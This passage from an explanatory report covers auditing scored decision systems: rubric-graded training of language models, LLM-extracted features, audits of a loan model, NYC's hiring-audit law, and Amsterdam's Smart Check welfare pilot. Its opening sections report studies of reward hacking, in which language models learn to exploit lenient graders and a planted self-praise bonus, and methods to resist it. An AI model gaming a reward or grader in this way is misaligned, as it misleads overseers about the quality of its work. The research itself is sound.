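Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model on medical and science rubrics, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of the newly accepted criteria, by weight, that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

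| Grader used in training | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The grader sometimes accepted part of a compound criterion, as when it counts a stiff neck alone as meeting the second headache criterion. It also credited claims that the answer never stated, and it accepted text that was on topic but didn't make the required point. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions. On HealthBench, a partly independent check, the medical model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong grader reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

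A better grader did not solve the problem of missing criteria. After medical training with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less often correct. A likely reason is that 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, while only 8.6 percent depended on avoiding faults or verifying facts. The evidence is correlational, and the panel consists of language models that may share blind spots. But shared biases would not easily explain why the panel's preference reversed, which suggests that the rubric left out something that affects the panel's judgments.

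Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known flaw in the reward, a bonus for an irrelevant feature such as self-praise, to see when the model would learn to exploit it. The model did so in six of eight set-ups, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation began sooner when the feature had tended to appear in good answers early in training. With the bonus for self-praise, the model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

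Two recent methods are meant to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step, and 30 to 50 percent worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training.

### Features read from documents

A language model can also read documents about a person and fill in named features for a simple statistical model. Butler and colleagues do this with ten yes-or-no questions about loan applicants. *Scaling Clinician-Grade Feature Generation from Clinical Notes with Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) presents SNOW, in which several language-model agents propose features, extract them from clinical notes and validate them without human help.

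| Source of the features | AUC |
|---|---|
| Clinicians working by hand | 0.771 ± 0.036 |
| SNOW | 0.761 ± 0.046 |
| Baseline features only | 0.691 ± 0.079 |

SNOW came close to the clinicians and did better than automatic methods that represent the notes as unnamed numbers. These figures measure how well SNOW predicts, but they don't test its features, which may carry information beyond their names. SNOW's validation agent is a weak safeguard, because language models tend to repeat each other's mistakes. A better test would compare values patient by patient where clinicians and SNOW defined the same feature. Such a test is easier with narrow questions, such as the one Butler and colleagues used about revolving debt.

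### Checking the criteria, weights and grades

If a developer publishes a rubric, anyone can examine all its criteria and points. Without running any model, a doctor can notice that the headache rubric ignores dosage, and someone adding up the points can find that 90 percent of the weight rewards adding things. Reading 48,562 criteria is too much for one person, but a team could divide the work. The rubric is not enough when part of the score comes from elsewhere, such as the ordinary reward model in OpenAI's rule-based rewards, ArmoRM's network for setting weights, or a grader that gives one overall rating.

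The reader can recompute the sum from the grades, but checking the grades means judging the answers again, which is practical only for a sample. If experts recheck 200 random grades and find 20 wrong, the true error rate is probably between 6 and 15 percent, but the reader still can't tell whether a particular answer outside the sample got the right grade. Because physicians often disagree, more than one expert has to check each grade in the sample.

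The sample has to come from the answers the score will be used on. Before training, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on about 17 percent of medical criteria. By the end of training, the panel rejected 65 percent of the weight GPT-4o-mini had newly credited. A check made only before training would have missed most of these errors, because the answers that caused them did not yet exist.

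## What an audit of a two-stage system establishes

Rechecking a sample of rubric grades tests only one part of a system. A fuller audit has five steps: reading the final layer, recomputing real cases, comparing outputs between groups, checking the intermediate estimates against independent measurements (component validation), and reviewing the training data and development records. Each step can miss a fault that another would find.

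Suppose the loan system's upstream model learned what a steady income looks like mainly from salaried people, so its estimate a is too low by 0.2 for self-employed applicants. Since a is a probability, 60 percent of self-employed applicants with an estimate of 0.4 actually have a steady income. The error lowers each self-employed applicant's score by 200 × 0.2 = 40 points. If the refused applicant is self-employed, her estimate should have been 0.6, and she should have received the loan with a score of 300 + 120 + 90 = 510 instead of 470.

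| Step | Access it needs | What it can establish | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the final layer | The formula and cut-off | Which inputs count, in which direction and how much | Wrong inputs, and software that departs from the formula |
| Recomputation | The formula, plus recorded inputs and scores | Whether the system applied the formula to real cases | Errors already present in the inputs |
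| Comparing outputs by group | Scores or decisions, and each person's group | Whether groups get different results | The cause of a difference, and faults affecting groups nobody recorded |
| Component validation | Recorded estimates and independent measurements | Whether an estimate is accurate, overall and for each group | Badly chosen weights, cut-offs or outcomes |
| Review of data and records | Training data, labels, code and test reports | How a fault arose, and what the builders knew | Faults that appear only in use |

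### Reading the formula and repeating the sum

Reading the loan formula takes a few minutes and can expose a bad rule. An applicant with a = 1 reaches the cut-off of 500 even if she has never paid a bill on time. Nobody with an estimate below 0.5 can pass, because a perfect payment record adds only 100 points. An auditor might object to either rule. But the weights are the same whether or not a is accurate for self-employed people, so reading the formula doesn't reveal that fault.

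To recompute the scores, the auditor needs each application's values of a and b and the score the lender recorded for it. The refused applicant's 0.4 and 0.9 give 470, which matches her record. If 300 randomly chosen cases all match, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the software departs from the formula in no more than about 1 percent of cases. The swapped formulas in OxRec were an error of this kind.

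The auditor could also rerun the upstream model on her bank statements. If the lender has kept the version it used at the time, the model will make the same mistake and return 0.4 again. This rules out a mistyped estimate or an unrecorded update, but it doesn't reveal the model's mistake.

A large final layer is impractical to read. The SCHUFA score has twelve criteria, which one person can go through in an evening. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) counts how many conditions, such as "age above 50", a reviewer would have to read in several kinds of model. One is the explainable boosting machine, which many researchers classify as interpretable. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a small table for some pairs of features. On a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, it had 12,593 conditions, while XGBoost, which Krishnamoorthy classes as opaque, had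 1,478. At ten seconds per condition, reading the explainable boosting machine would take 35 hours.

That dataset is an extreme case. The median over all twelve datasets was 514 conditions for the explainable boosting machine and 1,034 for XGBoost. The count treats every step of a curve as a separate item, although a person can take in a smooth curve at a glance. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that the count measures workload and not difficulty. It also favours Krishnamoorthy's own design, which needed 46 conditions on the breast-cancer data but had a slightly lower AUC (0.987 compared with 0.996).

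A single prediction from the explainable boosting machine used about 29 conditions on average, compared with 279 for XGBoost. A person can therefore get a short explanation of one decision, even though the model is too long to read in full. To rule out a bad rule anywhere in the model, an auditor still has to examine all of it, probably with software.

### Comparing outcomes between groups

An auditor can compare outcomes between groups without seeing the formula, so lawmakers can require this comparison even where companies keep their models secret. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires it for software that screens job applicants or employees up for promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer's main duties are to have an independent auditor test the software every year, publish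 a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get its impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The duties that DLA Piper lists do not include reaching a particular ratio. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls these checks disparate impact audits instead of bias audits, because they measure only one type of bias and only by race and gender.

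An audit of this kind could easily miss the fault in the loan system. Suppose the lender approves 60 percent of employees and 40 percent of self-employed applicants, and 15 percent of both men and women are self-employed. The approval rate is then 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 57 percent for each sex, and the impact ratio is 1. An auditor who compared employment types would get a ratio of 0.67 and have good reason to investigate, but the ratio would be the same if self-employed applicants really had less steady incomes.

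Local Law 144 also leaves out many uses of hiring software. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer who weighs a score and an interview equally therefore seems to fall outside the law.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the city's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer protection department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 percent never reached the department.

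The 17 problems are potential violations, so the number of actual violations may be lower. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations and plans to ask for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Even so, publishing the audits did not ensure that anyone would examine them competently.

### Choosing what a regulator sees

A regulator may want to know more than a lender's approval rates but be unable to read the lender's whole model. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse this situation as a game between the two. The lender wants the most accurate model, while the regulator cares about accuracy but also has another aim, such as a smaller gap between the scores of majority and minority applicants.

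The regulator cannot take in a complex model, only a simple description of it: the coefficients from a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables. She can insist on a model simple enough to see in full, or she can allow a complex model and prescribe the coefficients in its description. If she prescribes them, the lender's best choice is

score = β·s + r(x)

Here s is the set of described variables, β contains the regulator's coefficients, and r is the remainder of the lender's preferred model, which the regulator does not see.

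Let m_L be the lender's ideal model and m_R the regulator's. When the two disagree about the right scores, the regulator does better with the complex model if and only if

min E[(m_L − m_R − β·s)²] < min E[(m_R − β·s)²]

where each minimum is over the coefficients β. The left side measures how badly a few variables describe the disagreement, and the right side how badly they describe the regulator's ideal model. She should therefore insist on a simple model only if the disagreement is at least as hard to describe as her ideal model.

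The inequality also implies that the regulator should ask about the variables that best predict the disagreement. Blattner and colleagues call an explanation that uses these variables a targeted explanation. Many existing tools produce what they call an agnostic explanation, which uses the variables that best summarise the model as a whole.

The test used about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a card in 2012, with 518 variables per file. The complex model used boosted trees, the simple one was a linear regression on five variables, and each explanation also used five variables. The simulated lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85 percent.

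| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates between majority and minority applicants | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unconstrained | 4.5 percentage points | 0.0934 |
| Simple | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, with an agnostic explanation | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a targeted explanation | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

With the targeted explanation, the complex model had a smaller approval gap and a smaller error than the simple one. Even the simple model that best suited the regulator's aims had a gap of 1.0 points and an error of 0.1142. In a second test, on losses in a recession, complex models with explanations again did better than simple ones. But that test made the artificial assumption that everyone in a sample of recently rejected applicants would default in a recession and repay in normal times.

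These results are good evidence against requiring five-variable regressions, but weaker evidence against readable models in general, because a full scorecard would probably have predicted better. The targeted explanation reduced the gap in average predicted repayment from 10.1 percentage points to 4.0, and the remaining gap would matter if the lender also used the scores to set interest rates. The lender in the game wants only accuracy, but a lender that wanted to exclude minority applicants could build the difference into r, where the regulator would not see it.

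For the loan system, a regulator concerned about self-employed people should ask how the estimate a varies with employment type, even if other facts affect the estimate more. She would learn that self-employed applicants tend to get lower estimates. To find out whether those estimates are too low, she would need evidence about the applicants' incomes.

### Checking the estimate against real incomes

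To check a for self-employed people, the auditor could obtain the following year's business accounts of 100 such applicants with estimates near 0.4. About 60 of them would turn out to have a steady income, rather than the 40 that their estimates imply, and chance would rarely move the figure by more than 10.

A random sample of applicants would probably not reveal the fault. If 15 percent of applicants with an estimate of 0.4 are self-employed, a sample of 100 of them would contain about 85 × 0.4 + 15 × 0.6 = 43 people with a steady income. An auditor could not distinguish that from chance variation around the expected 40. The auditor has to suspect the right group in advance, or check enough people to compare many groups.

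The measurement also has to be independent of the model. A second model that reads the same bank statements might make the same assumption about salaries. Tax records that contain only annual totals cannot show whether money arrived regularly. Once the auditor has a better value, substituting it for the model's estimate shows whether the error changed the decision.

Repayment records can reveal the fault without any evidence about income. A self-employed borrower who scored 520 should have scored 560. If a and b predict repayment equally well for both kinds of borrower, self-employed people with 520 points will repay about as reliably as employees with 560. The auditor might find, for example, that 5 percent of self-employed borrowers with 520 points default, compared with 8 percent of employees with 520.

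This evidence is incomplete because the lender has no repayment records for the people it refused, including everyone the fault pushed below 500. It could approve a random sample of applicants just under the cut-off to see whether they repay, at the risk of some losses. The records also don't show which input is wrong, since b could be the one that underrates self-employed people. Blattner and colleagues add that outcomes often arrive late, and that a regulator who sees only outcomes cannot easily tell a bad model from bad circumstances.

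Even if the estimates were accurate, the lender would still have to justify giving steady income a weight of 200 and setting the cut-off at 500.

The fault could have come from the training data, for instance if the builders had labelled only regular salaries as steady income. They would then need to relabel the data and retrain the model, because adding 40 points for every self-employed applicant would leave the estimate itself wrong.

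### Amsterdam's readable welfare model

Amsterdam's trial of a model called Smart Check shows how a fault can go unnoticed despite careful reading and extensive testing before use. The city chose an explainable boosting machine to predict which welfare applications needed investigation. The model used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications with a risk score above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

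The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted Deloitte, data protection officials and a council that represents welfare recipients. The council opposed the project, and its objections led the city to drop some features, including age. People without technical training could therefore use the list of features to change the model.

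The builders trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, and these records had several problems that would not be visible in the model's curves. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom that analysed the model, points out that the labels may reflect caseworkers' biases. The city admitted that labelling was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of the population.

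The city also had to choose what to equalise between groups. For the first model, Lighthouse Reports gives these figures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

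The first three measures show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows one for Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. To reduce the gap, it reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants who had needed investigation and more to those who had not. It then ran a pilot with nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023.

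| Stage | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| First model, before the pilot | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and non-Western applicants almost twice as likely as Western ones | Men 14% more likely |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Western and non-Western applicants about equal | Little improvement for men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch applicants more likely | Women 22% more likely |

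The model also failed at its main task. In internal tests it had appeared to be 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers, but in the pilot it flagged more applications than they had, instead of fewer, and was hardly any better at finding those that needed investigation. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023.

According to the Pulitzer Center, a caseworker reviewed each application in the pilot at the same time as the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworker's first review, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison between the model and caseworkers depends on figures from an earlier period and is less reliable.

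The pilot may also have been too small to measure the gap between women and men. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11 percent of the women and 9 percent of the men. That is a relative gap of 22 percent, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. The city's decision to stop is still easy to defend, because the city could no longer show that the model was fair, and the model had not reduced the number of investigations.

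Lighthouse Reports could explain the excess of flagged applications fairly well by comparing the training data with the real population. A model trained on data in which half the cases need investigation will overestimate how many do in a population where the share is lower, and a higher cut-off would have corrected the excess. The reversal of the bias was harder to explain, even though everyone involved could read the model.

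The city's public documentation describes the model as it looked before the pilot. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a Dutch government register, marks Smart Check as out of use. But the September 2025 version still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it is better than staff at identifying which applications to investigate. An auditor who relied on this entry alone would be wrong on both points.

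An audit of a model alone cannot show whether the people it would replace do better. Amsterdam's welfare checks remained biased after the city ended its trial of a model, because it returned to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants.

### How much access an auditor needs

The simplest kind of access lets an auditor submit cases and see the scores, which is enough for some useful tests. The auditor of the loan system could submit two invented sets of bank statements that differ only in whether the income is labelled as salary or as payments from clients. A difference in the scores would show that the system treats the two kinds of income differently. But the auditor would have to think of that test first, and could not easily tell which stage caused the difference without the formula and the recorded estimates.

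Further access lets an auditor look for faults that nobody has thought to test from outside. With the upstream model's code and parameters, the auditor can confirm which version is in use and trace how it handles deposits. With the training data and labels, the auditor can check whether the model learned from too few self-employed people. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes a two-year effort to obtain the training data, model file and code for another welfare system. The city of Rotterdam told the reporters that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Outsiders with enough access can run such tests when the operator has not.

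Some steps of an audit cost much less than others. Recomputing a few hundred loan scores requires little more than a spreadsheet, and most lenders could afford to check the incomes of 200 applicants. A review of code and training data takes specialists a long time, and Lighthouse Reports spent eight months on its Amsterdam analysis, so companies and agencies have some grounds to object that deeper access costs too much. A regulator could require the first two checks routinely and reserve a full review for systems that fail them.

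The second objection is that a lender may want to keep its model secret from competitors, which Blattner and colleagues cite as one reason a regulator might have to work with simple descriptions. But a lender can show its model to an auditor bound to secrecy without publishing it, much as companies must show claimed trade secrets to an authority or court under C-203/22.

Personal data are harder to share. Amsterdam gave the reporters its code, documentation and several versions of the model, but European privacy law barred the city from releasing individual applicants' records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the reporters instead wrote tests, city officials ran them on the real data, and the city returned only totals. The results covered eight demographic groupings, three datasets, and the model before and after reweighting. The tests showed that the model wrongly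 flagged parents more often than other applicants, a disparity the city had not examined.

This arrangement protected the applicants' privacy but limited what the reporters could test. For instance, they had separate totals for sex and nationality, so they could not calculate how the model treated migrant women without asking for another test. One of the city's informal advisers had worried about that group. The reporters also had to trust the city to run the tests properly and report the true results, although they saw no sign that it had altered anything.

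Because of poor record-keeping, the city also could not reproduce the original split of the data into training and test sets when it repeated parts of its analysis. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were much the same. A lender could avoid this problem by storing the estimate, the model version and the input data for every decision. Without those records, even an auditor with full access to the current model might be unable to find out why the refused applicant received an estimate of 0.4.
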